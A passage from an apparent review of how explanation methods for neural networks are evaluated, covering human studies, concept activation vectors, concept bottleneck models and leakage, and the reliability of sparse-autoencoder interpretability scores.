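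Participants again judged their own understanding poorly. At 100% correctness, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55%, where most were close to guessing, 40% and 37% still agreed.

In the simulation, the researchers knew the correct explanation exactly and participants could not fall back on knowledge of dogs or foxes, so the loss of accuracy can be attributed to errors in the heatmaps. But the percentages do not apply to real explanations. A real method's errors may be scattered across the input instead of shifting one region, and an overlap of 85% does not correspond to any particular deletion score. The simulated AI was also never wrong, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to a correct explanation of a bad rule, such as relying on snow. Every participant had a heatmap, so it is unclear whether a 70% correct heatmap is useless or worse than none.

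### How often do researchers test explanations with people?

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. About one in five tested the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning selected examples that looked convincing.

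The title of Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, suggests that such tests are far rarer. The difference comes largely from how they counted. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research literature, then searched the titles and abstracts for a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". They checked the 253 matching papers by hand and found that 128 had tested an explanation method with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

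The search terms did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study", as Baer and colleagues' does, would count towards the 18,254 but not the 128. The true share is therefore probably higher than 0.7%, though Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would leave it at 7%. One in five is the more reliable figure for papers that introduce new methods at leading conferences, although it covers the period up to 2020.

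Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues did find were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants only whether an explanation seemed explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one.

### Should people have the final say?

Suh and colleagues call human testing the gold standard for claims of explainability. They compare an untested explanation method to a drug that a company sells without clinical trials because it trusts the underlying biology. Even a short explanation in plain language can confuse its readers.

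Other researchers, cited by Nauta and colleagues, object that people prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, and so penalise methods that describe the model more accurately. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how this happens. When a heatmap marks the object in a picture, viewers conclude that the heatmap is correct and the network used the object, although it may have used something else. When a heatmap looks wrong, viewers can't tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault.

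This objection is convincing when people only rate explanations, but much weaker for forward simulation, where they predict the model's output and are scored against it. A plausible but false explanation of the snow-based classifier might highlight the animals' faces, and participants who believed it would make wrong predictions about huskies on snow. The test must include such pictures, because if the model always behaves as people expect, they can predict its output from their own knowledge, without the explanation.

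Forward simulation can still reward a false explanation. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the model uses only x₁, participants who conclude that it uses x₂ will predict its outputs perfectly. AXE has the same weakness. Forward simulation can also give a true explanation a low score. A full list of a network's parameters describes it completely, as Colin and colleagues note, but no one could use the list to predict anything. People may also overlook evidence in an explanation, as the participants who weren't warned about spurious signals apparently did with the faulty dog-breed classifiers.

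Researchers should therefore use human tests to judge whether an explanation helps its intended users, but not whether it describes the model correctly. Checking correctness requires experiments on the model, such as changing x₂ alone. These experiments are worth doing first because they cost less and can rule out some methods before anyone recruits participants, as Adebayo and colleagues did by randomising networks.

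## Why explain in human concepts, and how are concept explanations tested?

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "fire engine" and a heatmap highlights the side of the vehicle, which is red, box-shaped and covered in shiny panels. A classifier that responded only to the colour could produce the same heatmap as one that responded only to the shape, but the two would behave differently if the vehicle were painted yellow. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes such heatmaps as giving the "where" without the "what". Colin and colleagues suspected the same gap when heatmaps failed to help people with the fox images.

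A concept is a property that people have a word for, such as "red" or "striped". An explanation that uses concepts can show that redness raises the score for "fire engine" across the whole class instead of in one picture, and the reader doesn't have to guess what a patch of pixels stands for. But someone has to decide which pictures count as examples of "red" and connect the word to numbers inside the network, and they can make mistakes in both steps.

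### Concept activation vectors

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the method that *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced, explains a network that has already been trained. It works as follows:

1. The analyst collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the training data.
2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations of one layer, meaning the numbers that its units output.
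3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples and scaled to length 1.
4. For each picture x of a class such as "zebra", the analyst calculates how fast the class score h would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction v. This directional derivative is S(x) = ∇h(x) · v, where ∇h(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations.
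5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose a layer has two units and the vector for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). For one zebra picture the gradient is (2, −1), so S = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, and moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score. For another picture the gradient is (−1, 1), so S = −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. Because the TCAV score counts only the sign of S, a concept that barely raises each picture's zebra score can still get a TCAV score of 1.

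Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so the analyst repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5. The repetition matters most near the output, where a class score can be a weighted sum of the activations. In that case the gradient is the same for every picture, so almost any vector scores exactly 0 or 1.

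Passing the test is still weak evidence that a concept matters. With 500 runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of only 0.52 is significantly different from 0.5. The runs also share the same concept examples, so even thirty arbitrary pictures used as a "concept" could score consistently above or below 0.5 because of traits they happen to have in common. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a stricter test, which compares the concept's scores with those of random concepts.

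In two widely used image classifiers, TCAV showed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had been trained to recognise gender. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a high score for the class "mild" to aneurysms, which indicate a more severe stage. The network often graded mild cases too severely, and the doctor the researchers consulted wanted to tell it to give aneurysms less weight.

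A test with a partly known answer used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom. The researchers trained four networks, varying how often the word matched the object, and measured each one's accuracy on photographs without words. For cabs, accuracy suggested that every network relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, both accuracy and the picture's TCAV score rose with the share of mismatched words. Accuracy is only an approximate ground truth here, for the same reason as with the dogs and birds on matching backgrounds.

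Since TCAV tests only the concepts that someone names, Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score for checking whether a set of concepts leaves anything out:

completeness = (accuracy from the concept scores alone − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

Here a concept score measures how far a picture's activations point in the concept's direction. If the model is right 90% of the time, predictions from the concept scores are right 70% of the time, and guessing is right 50% of the time, completeness is 0.5. Completeness cannot be divided among the concepts. In Yeh and colleagues' example, the output depends on whether an odd number of independent concepts are present. All the concepts together have a completeness of 1, but leaving out any one reduces it to 0. A high completeness also doesn't show that the vectors represent the concepts they are named after, because a set of independent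 random vectors would preserve all the information too if it had as many vectors as the layer has units.

### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers can build concepts into a model instead of searching for them in a trained network. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, a concept predictor turns the input into a score for each named concept, and a label predictor turns those scores into the output. The concept scores are both the explanation and a step in the computation, and a user can change them.

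Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, illustrate this with skin cancer. A model might first estimate whether a picture of a skin lesion shows streaks and dots, both of which doctors look for, and then estimate the probability of melanoma. Suppose the label predictor computes the log-odds as

−2 + 3 × streaks + 1 × dots.

With a score of 0.9 for streaks and 0 for dots, the log-odds are 0.7 and the probability is 67%. If a doctor sees no streaks in the picture and sets the streak score to 0, the probability falls to 12%.

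Training requires concept labels as well as final labels. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. In joint training, the concept predictor and label predictor learn together, so training also adjusts the concept scores to improve the final label prediction.

The concept predictor can also be a language model that answers fixed questions about an input. A rule then turns the answers into a decision. Asking a model to explain itself in concepts is different, because the request can change the model's answer. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), four multimodal language models classified pictures, and their average accuracy fell from 93.8% without an explanation to 90.1% when they had to justify their answers in formal logic.

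### Whose examples, and how many concepts?

Naming the concepts behind a decision requires pictures labelled with those concepts, and the choice of pictures can change the explanation. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same classifier of 365 scene types using two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal. One simple method approximates the classifier's output by a weighted sum of concepts. Its explanation of "hockey arena" used grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Another method, which names individual units of the network, gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the collection. For example, one unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

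Concept activation vectors were no more stable. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors learned from ADE20k and Pascal for 32 concepts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was about 0.08, although the vectors recognised their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal, so recognising a concept evidently does not determine the vector's direction. They advise using images similar to those the model was trained on, but few image collections have concept labels.

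Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether the model could have used the concepts that appear in explanations of its predictions. One explanation of "bathroom" uses the concepts "toilet" and "shower". This relies on the assumption that the network detects these objects before it recognises the room. To measure how well a linear classifier could detect each concept from a network's activations, they used average precision adjusted for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43%, but the five concepts that explained it scored between 10% and 40%.

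The comparison favours the scenes because the classifier was trained on them directly, while the concepts were detected with a linear classifier on existing activations. A network may also respond to evidence of a shower that is too weak to detect one reliably. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt an explanation based on an object the network can hardly recognise.

People's ability to use concept explanations is also limited. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 online participants a picture, a list of concepts, and formulas that scored four classes by the concepts present. Participants marked the concepts they saw and then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example pictures per class instead.

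| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the picture that participants recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model outputs predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

The second row's percentages for concept explanations come from applying the formulas to the concepts participants marked. The study used only pictures for which the correct concepts gave the model's answer, so perfect recognition would have scored 100%. The errors therefore came from participants overlooking concepts or seeing ones that weren't there.

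The paper's well-known limit of 32 concepts rests mainly on what participants preferred. They saw how many predictions an explanation of each length accounted for, and chose the length they liked best. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Nobody was tested on explanations with 64 concepts, and participants predicted no worse with 32 than with 16. The experiment shows that long lists are slow to use and unpopular, but not that people stop understanding explanations at 32 concepts. It does cast doubt on explanations with hundreds of concepts, which several existing methods produce.

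### When concepts occur together

Correlated concepts cause problems similar to those of correlated input features. Suppose one unit of a layer responds to stripes and another to grass, and the analyst's striped examples are all zebras on grassland. The linear classifier can use both units to distinguish these examples from random pictures, so the vector for "striped" might be (0.71, 0.71). A class such as "golf course", whose score depends only on the grass unit, then has a positive directional derivative for every picture. Its TCAV score for "striped" is therefore 1, although stripes do not affect the class score.

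*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* notes that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. It suggests using relative vectors, such as one that separates striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones instead of from random pictures. If the striped, dotted and meshed pictures all have grass in the background, the grass doesn't help the classifier tell them apart, so the vector doesn't reflect it. Sorting pictures by their similarity to a vector can also expose a bad set of examples. When the researchers sorted striped pictures by similarity to the "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, presumably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits.

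Noise can make a concept vector point in the wrong direction even if no concepts co-occur. In the suppressor example from medicine, the best classifier gave weight to a measurement that was unrelated to the disease. The same can happen inside a network. Suppose the first unit's activation is C − a₂, where C is 1 with the concept and −1 without it, and a₂ is the second unit's activation, which is unrelated to the concept. The best linear classifier adds the two activations, so the vector is again (0.71, 0.71). A class whose score is a₂ gets a TCAV score of 1, yet adding the concept to a picture would leave a₂ unchanged. This may also help explain Ramaswamy and colleagues' low similarities, since the classifier has to cancel different noise in collections with different backgrounds.

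A causal concept effect avoids both errors. It compares each picture with a version that differs only in the concept:

effect = average of [f(picture with the concept) − f(same picture without it)].

Adding stripes to a photograph of a golf course would not change the model's "golf course" score. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in only one concept. But a generator trained on ordinary photographs may add grass whenever it adds stripes, which would bring back the correlation between them. Some concepts cannot vary alone either, since a bird with a longer beak also has a differently shaped head.

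The concept predictors in bottleneck models have the same weakness. Researchers usually test them on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with attributes such as wing colour. They generally reduce the attributes to 112 concepts and take a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even for parts that aren't visible. A model can then get every concept right by recognising the species and outputting the labels its photographs share.

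*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found signs that models do something like this. The majority labels agree with what annotators recorded for individual photographs only 82% of the time, but bottleneck models match the majority labels about 95% of the time. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, so a careful reader of the photographs might do better than 82%, but much of it concerns parts that are not visible in the photograph.

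Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which each concept score depends on a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so that they could see where the evidence came from. When they trained it on the majority labels, the patch it used was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. It often predicted the colour of the body from the head, which is a good guide to the species. When they trained it on the labels of individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, though it still rarely used the tail for tail concepts or the legs for leg concepts.

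This also undermines users' corrections to concept scores. If the score for "curved beak" tracks the species, the label predictor learns to use it as evidence of the species. When a user looks at the beak and changes the score, the new number describes the beak's shape, but the predictor still uses it as evidence of the species.

### Two measures of leakage

A predicted concept can carry more information than its name suggests. Researchers call the excess leakage and define it by mutual information, I(A; B), which is the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B on average. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it and Y the final label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the two standard conditions:

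leakage between concept and task: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Suppose a model must predict which of two equally common species a bird belongs to. Half of all birds have red wings, and wing colour is unrelated to species. The model scores the concept "red wings" at 0.9 for red-winged birds of species A and 0.8 for those of species B. For birds without red wings, it gives 0.2 and 0.1. Every score is correct when rounded to 0 or 1, but the exact scores also reveal the species. The concept therefore leaks one bit of information about the task when it should carry none. If the scores revealed beak length instead, the leakage would be between concepts. If red wings and long beaks are correlated in the birds themselves, only information beyond that correlation counts as leakage.

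In practice the representations are continuous and often consist of many numbers, so researchers can only estimate these quantities. The definitions also don't capture the fault that Saralajew and colleagues found. A model that recognises the species and perfectly reports that species' majority labels has Ĉᵢ = Cᵢ for every concept, so both measures show no leakage even if the model uses no information from the wings.

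### Fault or necessity?

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalize all the information that the concept scores carry about the input during training, and reward information about the label. On CUB, this raised the species accuracy of every type of bottleneck model they tried by 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points. The best reached 77.8%, compared with 91.9% for an ordinary network with no concepts. Their claim of consistent improvement does not hold on a collection of animal photographs, where several models became slightly less accurate. Higher accuracy is also poor evidence that leakage has fallen, because leakage can raise accuracy.

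Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is misguided because concept lists are almost always incomplete. A model cannot reliably identify reptiles if "scales" is not on its list, unless it receives that information some other way. In an experiment with only 22 of the CUB concepts, an independently trained bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with 500 extra unnamed units identified 73.3% and predicted the 22 concepts about as well.

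The proposal is to allow benign leakage. This requires the unnamed part of the representation, R, to contain all the information about the label that is in the input but missing from the concepts (sufficiency). It also requires each concept's own information to stay in the part that a user can correct (localisation). Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both by adding a loss that measures the model's error when all concepts have their true values. Correcting concepts did little to improve the large hybrid model's accuracy without this loss, but when the loss was added, accuracy rose as users corrected more concepts.

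The hybrid also seemed to use concepts much as an independent model does. On average, 4.3 of the hybrid's five units with the largest weights for a species were also in the independent model's top five, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random seeds. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why one should call the independent model interpretable but not the hybrid.

One answer is that 500 smaller weights can together outweigh five large ones. The independent model computes its answer from only 22 scores, so the scores account for that answer even when it is wrong. The hybrid's additional 26 points of accuracy come from units that nobody can interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any explanation from an incomplete list is partial, and that a partial explanation is worth more when the model is accurate. But although the independent model's list doesn't fully explain the bird's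 species, it contains everything that model uses to compute its answer, which the hybrid's list does not. The hybrid's unnamed units could also let something like the watermark on the horse photographs affect the output without it showing in any concept score. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

Successful corrections also do not prove that a model reasons with its concepts. In another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, 22 units of an ordinary network were overwritten with true concept values during training, but the network never had to predict the concepts itself. Correcting those units afterwards improved its accuracy. The network had learned to use the right values when someone supplied them, which is useful but gives little evidence of how it makes decisions without them.

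Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that correcting concepts can make predictions worse, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds.

Correcting a concept score can make a right answer wrong even when both conditions for benign leakage hold exactly. Suppose the label is whether a concept is present, which is true half the time. The concept score is wrong in 10% of cases, and an unnamed unit is on in exactly those cases. The label predictor reverses the score whenever that unit is on, so it is always right. If a user corrects a wrong score, the unit stays on, so the predictor reverses the corrected score and gives the wrong label. Espinosa Zarlenga had already warned that these conditions could not guarantee useful corrections, which also depend on the label predictor.

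Training on fully corrected concepts would penalise this predictor, but users rarely check every concept. For example, a model might rate an illness by counting how many of two findings, A and B, are present. If the patient has A but not B, and the model predicts B but not A, its count of 1 is correct by luck. A doctor who adds A without checking B raises the count to 2, while correcting both would bring it back to 1. This harm can occur without leakage, because it arises when errors that cancel each other are only partly corrected. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the model's error. They report that this makes harmful partial corrections much rarer and milder without reducing accuracy.

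### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Whether the leakage in existing models is benign depends on what information they leak. To estimate how much the concepts alone can achieve, Saralajew and colleagues first gave classifiers only the annotators' concept labels for each photograph. These classifiers identified the species correctly in at most 37.5% of photographs. This is not a strict ceiling, because one person labelled each photograph and made mistakes, and a score between 0 and 1 can legitimately convey degrees that a yes-or-no label cannot. But popular bottleneck models identify the species correctly in more than 70% of photographs.

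Part of the difference comes from information that is not in the concept scores. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers but shows the user only a summary score. It identified 76.9% of the species, while a new classifier trained on its summary scores identified 69.7%. When the models learned from the labels of individual photographs, this gap widened from 7 to 15 percentage points. For an ordinary, jointly trained bottleneck model, the gap was 4 points or less.

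The rest is in the scores. Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each score could depend on and measured how well the species could be identified from the scores alone.

| Area available to each concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
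| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

They conclude that most of the information about species comes from outside the patch where a concept should be visible. That is probably right, but the drop in species accuracy from 72% to 43% overstates it, because a small patch also hides legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing, as the fall in concept accuracy shows. Joint training had a clearer effect. With 33-pixel patches, it raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% by making the concept scores describe the birds less accurately, which lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

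A more direct test is to blur part of the bird. In the concept embedding model, blurring the part that a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, and the concept scores would have given a user almost no reason for the change.

Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage can be harmless when the concept list is incomplete. But their results make it hard to call the leakage on CUB benign, because the concept scores often don't track the features they are named after. Adding unnamed units to a model is a much less reasonable compromise when its "wing colour" score tracks the head instead of the wings.

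### Robots and Sudoku boards

Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB. Some of CUB's concept labels are missing, and others are noisy or subjective, which makes it difficult to tell whether a model or its labels are at fault. CUB also has no clear practical purpose. In June 2026 they released two artificial benchmarks in which they control the concepts and the rule that connects them to the label.

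In the first benchmark, a model sorts cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. There are 7,680 possible robots, each a known combination of parts. Researchers can leave a relevant part off the concept list, make two parts occur together at any chosen rate, or draw a part too small for people to see. This lets them create the incompleteness that Espinosa Zarlenga describes while knowing which information is missing. They can also measure a concept's causal effect without a generative model by changing one part and redrawing the robot. The benchmark compares the bottleneck model's accuracy after corrections with that of an ordinary network, since a bottleneck model that is less accurate even with an expert's help is of little use for decision support.

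In the second benchmark, a model checks handwritten Sudoku boards. Its 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. Small errors add up under this rule. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the model rejects 24% of valid boards. It can pass uncertain boards to a person, who checks a few concepts instead of the whole board. The benchmark's measure of success is

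work saved = share of boards the model decides − average share of concepts a person checks.

A model that decides 40% of the boards after people have checked 5% of the concepts saves 35% of the work. This saving measures how useful the model is, not whether its concept scores are pure, so a leaky model can do well on it.

Researchers can know the rule and still not know what a trained model has learned, as the earlier tests with artificial data showed. A network could recognise a robot's type from its feet and then report the hands that go with that type. Researchers can check for this by drawing robots with the feet of one type and the hands of the other and seeing which concept scores change. They cannot do this with CUB, which has no photographs of one bird species with another's wings.

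## Do the concepts found inside a model match human ones?

TCAV and concept bottleneck models both start from concepts that people have named, so they cannot reveal one that nobody thought of. Researchers can instead search a trained model for the concepts it represents and try to name them afterwards. Examining one neuron at a time rarely works, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network represents more concepts than a layer has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, and the activations x for any input are a sum of a few of these directions:

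x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …, where most of the a's are 0.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover the directions f from many examples of x, without any labels.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns

The encoder turns x into a list of unit activations z, which usually has many more entries than x. The decoder gives each unit j a fixed direction dⱼ and rebuilds the activations as x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … plus a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise the average of

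‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so that only a few units respond to any one input, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active units.

Suppose x = (3, 4) and three units have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activating the first two units at 3 and 4 reconstructs x exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Activating only the third unit, at 5, also reconstructs x exactly but has a penalty of 5λ, so training favours it. Neither term of the loss measures whether the units match human concepts, so researchers have to check this afterwards.

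### How language models describe and score the units

An SAE can have a million units, far too many for people to inspect. Researchers therefore show a language model the texts in which a unit is most active and ask it to write a short description, such as "terms related to measurements". A second language model, the scorer, reads the description and predicts where the unit is active in other texts. Its success is the unit's automated interpretability score. There are three common versions:

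- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts the unit's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Bills and colleagues introduced this in 2023 for ordinary neurons.
- **Detection.** The scorer decides which of several texts activate the unit.
- **Fuzzing.** The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

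These tests resemble forward simulation, except that a language model replaces the human participant and predicts the behavior of a single unit rather than the whole model. A low score may result from the unit itself or from a poor description of it. A high score shows that the description predicts when the unit is active, but doesn't show how the unit affects the model's output.

### Partly random autoencoders

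If these scores show that an SAE has discovered a model's concepts, an SAE kept from learning properly should score much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs with 73,728 units on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted kinds. In the first, the units' directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so training could adjust only each unit's threshold and direction.

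The second kind came close to the ordinary SAEs on every measure:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability (detection) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a labelled concept from the best single unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

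Guessing would score 0.5 on the second and third measures. The last measure tests, for example, whether changing some units makes the model answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French.

However, training can move these directions further from random than "near random" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any other direction that training selects, whereas two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. These SAEs could therefore learn a great deal. Stricter constraints lowered scores more. With fixed random directions, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to about 0.6, and with a random encoder only about 30% of units had an interpretability score above 0.7. Predicting a labelled concept was the least demanding test, since SAEs with fixed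 random directions matched ordinary ones at one setting, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of units, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, each occurring independently of the others. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each reconstructed 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. This gap arises partly because the most common eighth of the directions produces roughly 70% of the variation in such data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found rare concepts. When all directions were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none but still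 reconstructed about 67% of the variation.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than of SAEs, which seems right. The measures hardly respond to something that should matter, like a heatmap that barely changes when someone randomises the network.

### How much a unit's score depends on the examples

A score should also stay roughly the same when someone repeats the measurement. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored about 250 units from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random sample of activating examples, the language model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. They also compared three SAEs for each model.

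In an analysis of simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the sample of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the architecture of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) for less than 7%. Across all the scores and both models, the architecture never accounted for more than 11%.

The next table shows how consistently the procedure distinguished units on Pythia-160M, measured by intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between units. A value of 1 would mean perfect consistency, and a value near 0 means that a unit's score on one occasion barely predicts its score on the next.

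| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Sample of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A unit's score may reasonably change when the text collection changes, since a unit that responds to computer code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. That does not explain the changes in the second row, where the texts came from the same collection. For simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring units in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would. Anyone who studies a few units because they scored highly may therefore be choosing them largely by luck. Fuzzing scores changed even when only the wording of the description did.

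Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the scores cannot reliably show which SAE architecture is better. The comparison of 59% with 7% does not establish this, because it concerns the scores of single units, and researchers compare architectures by averaging over many. If the sampling noise is independent from unit to unit, averaging over 250 units makes it about 16 times smaller. The paper also reports that average scores were stable under most conditions. The choice of texts is a bigger problem for comparisons between papers, because it can shift the whole average. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections of texts. Someone comparing two papers that use different texts could easily mistake such a shift for an improvement in the SAE.

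### A rule that never reads the description

Besides being noisy, a score can also mislead if the test items give away their answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 randomly chosen units of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The tests were stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE units. Each activating example was a window of 17 tokens cut around the point where the unit was most active, so the peak fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of them, and the marks nearly always included that token. In the non-activating examples, a random sampler placed the marks, almost never on the ninth token.

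Chen therefore tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark, without using the description or the text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating examples, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had originally scored the units.

Neuronpedia did not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the website's code and had to infer which version of the code had produced them. The version affects where the marks fall in non-activating examples. If they fell at random positions, the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880, and it no longer beats the language models on significantly more than half of the tests. A second rule avoids this problem by counting the marks instead. It reached an accuracy of 0.969, because non-activating examples had a fixed number of marks that activating examples seldom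 had.

The result shows that a scorer could pass the test without reading anything, but not that the language models did. If they had relied on the ninth token, they would have scored higher than 0.838. The ninth token pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 examples per model, and in those the models rarely chose that answer.

Simulation tests can have a similar flaw. For each neuron, OpenAI's published test set begins with the texts that activate it most strongly. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts and none afterwards had a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat inflated.

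To test whether the descriptions contain real information, Chen cut windows from ordinary text at random points, which removes the clue from position. A commercial model called Jev then reached a correlation of 0.331 for 49 units when given each unit's own description, but only 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among the units, so the descriptions clearly help. Shuffling is an easy control that any study could report next to its scores, along with the best result of a rule that ignores the descriptions.

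### Matching units to concepts that people have labelled

Automated scores never ask whether a unit corresponds to a concept people already use. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, test this directly for SAEs trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They take pictures that people have labelled with concepts and look for units that are active in the same pictures. The measure of agreement is

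F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the unit's active pictures that show the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's pictures in which the unit is active.

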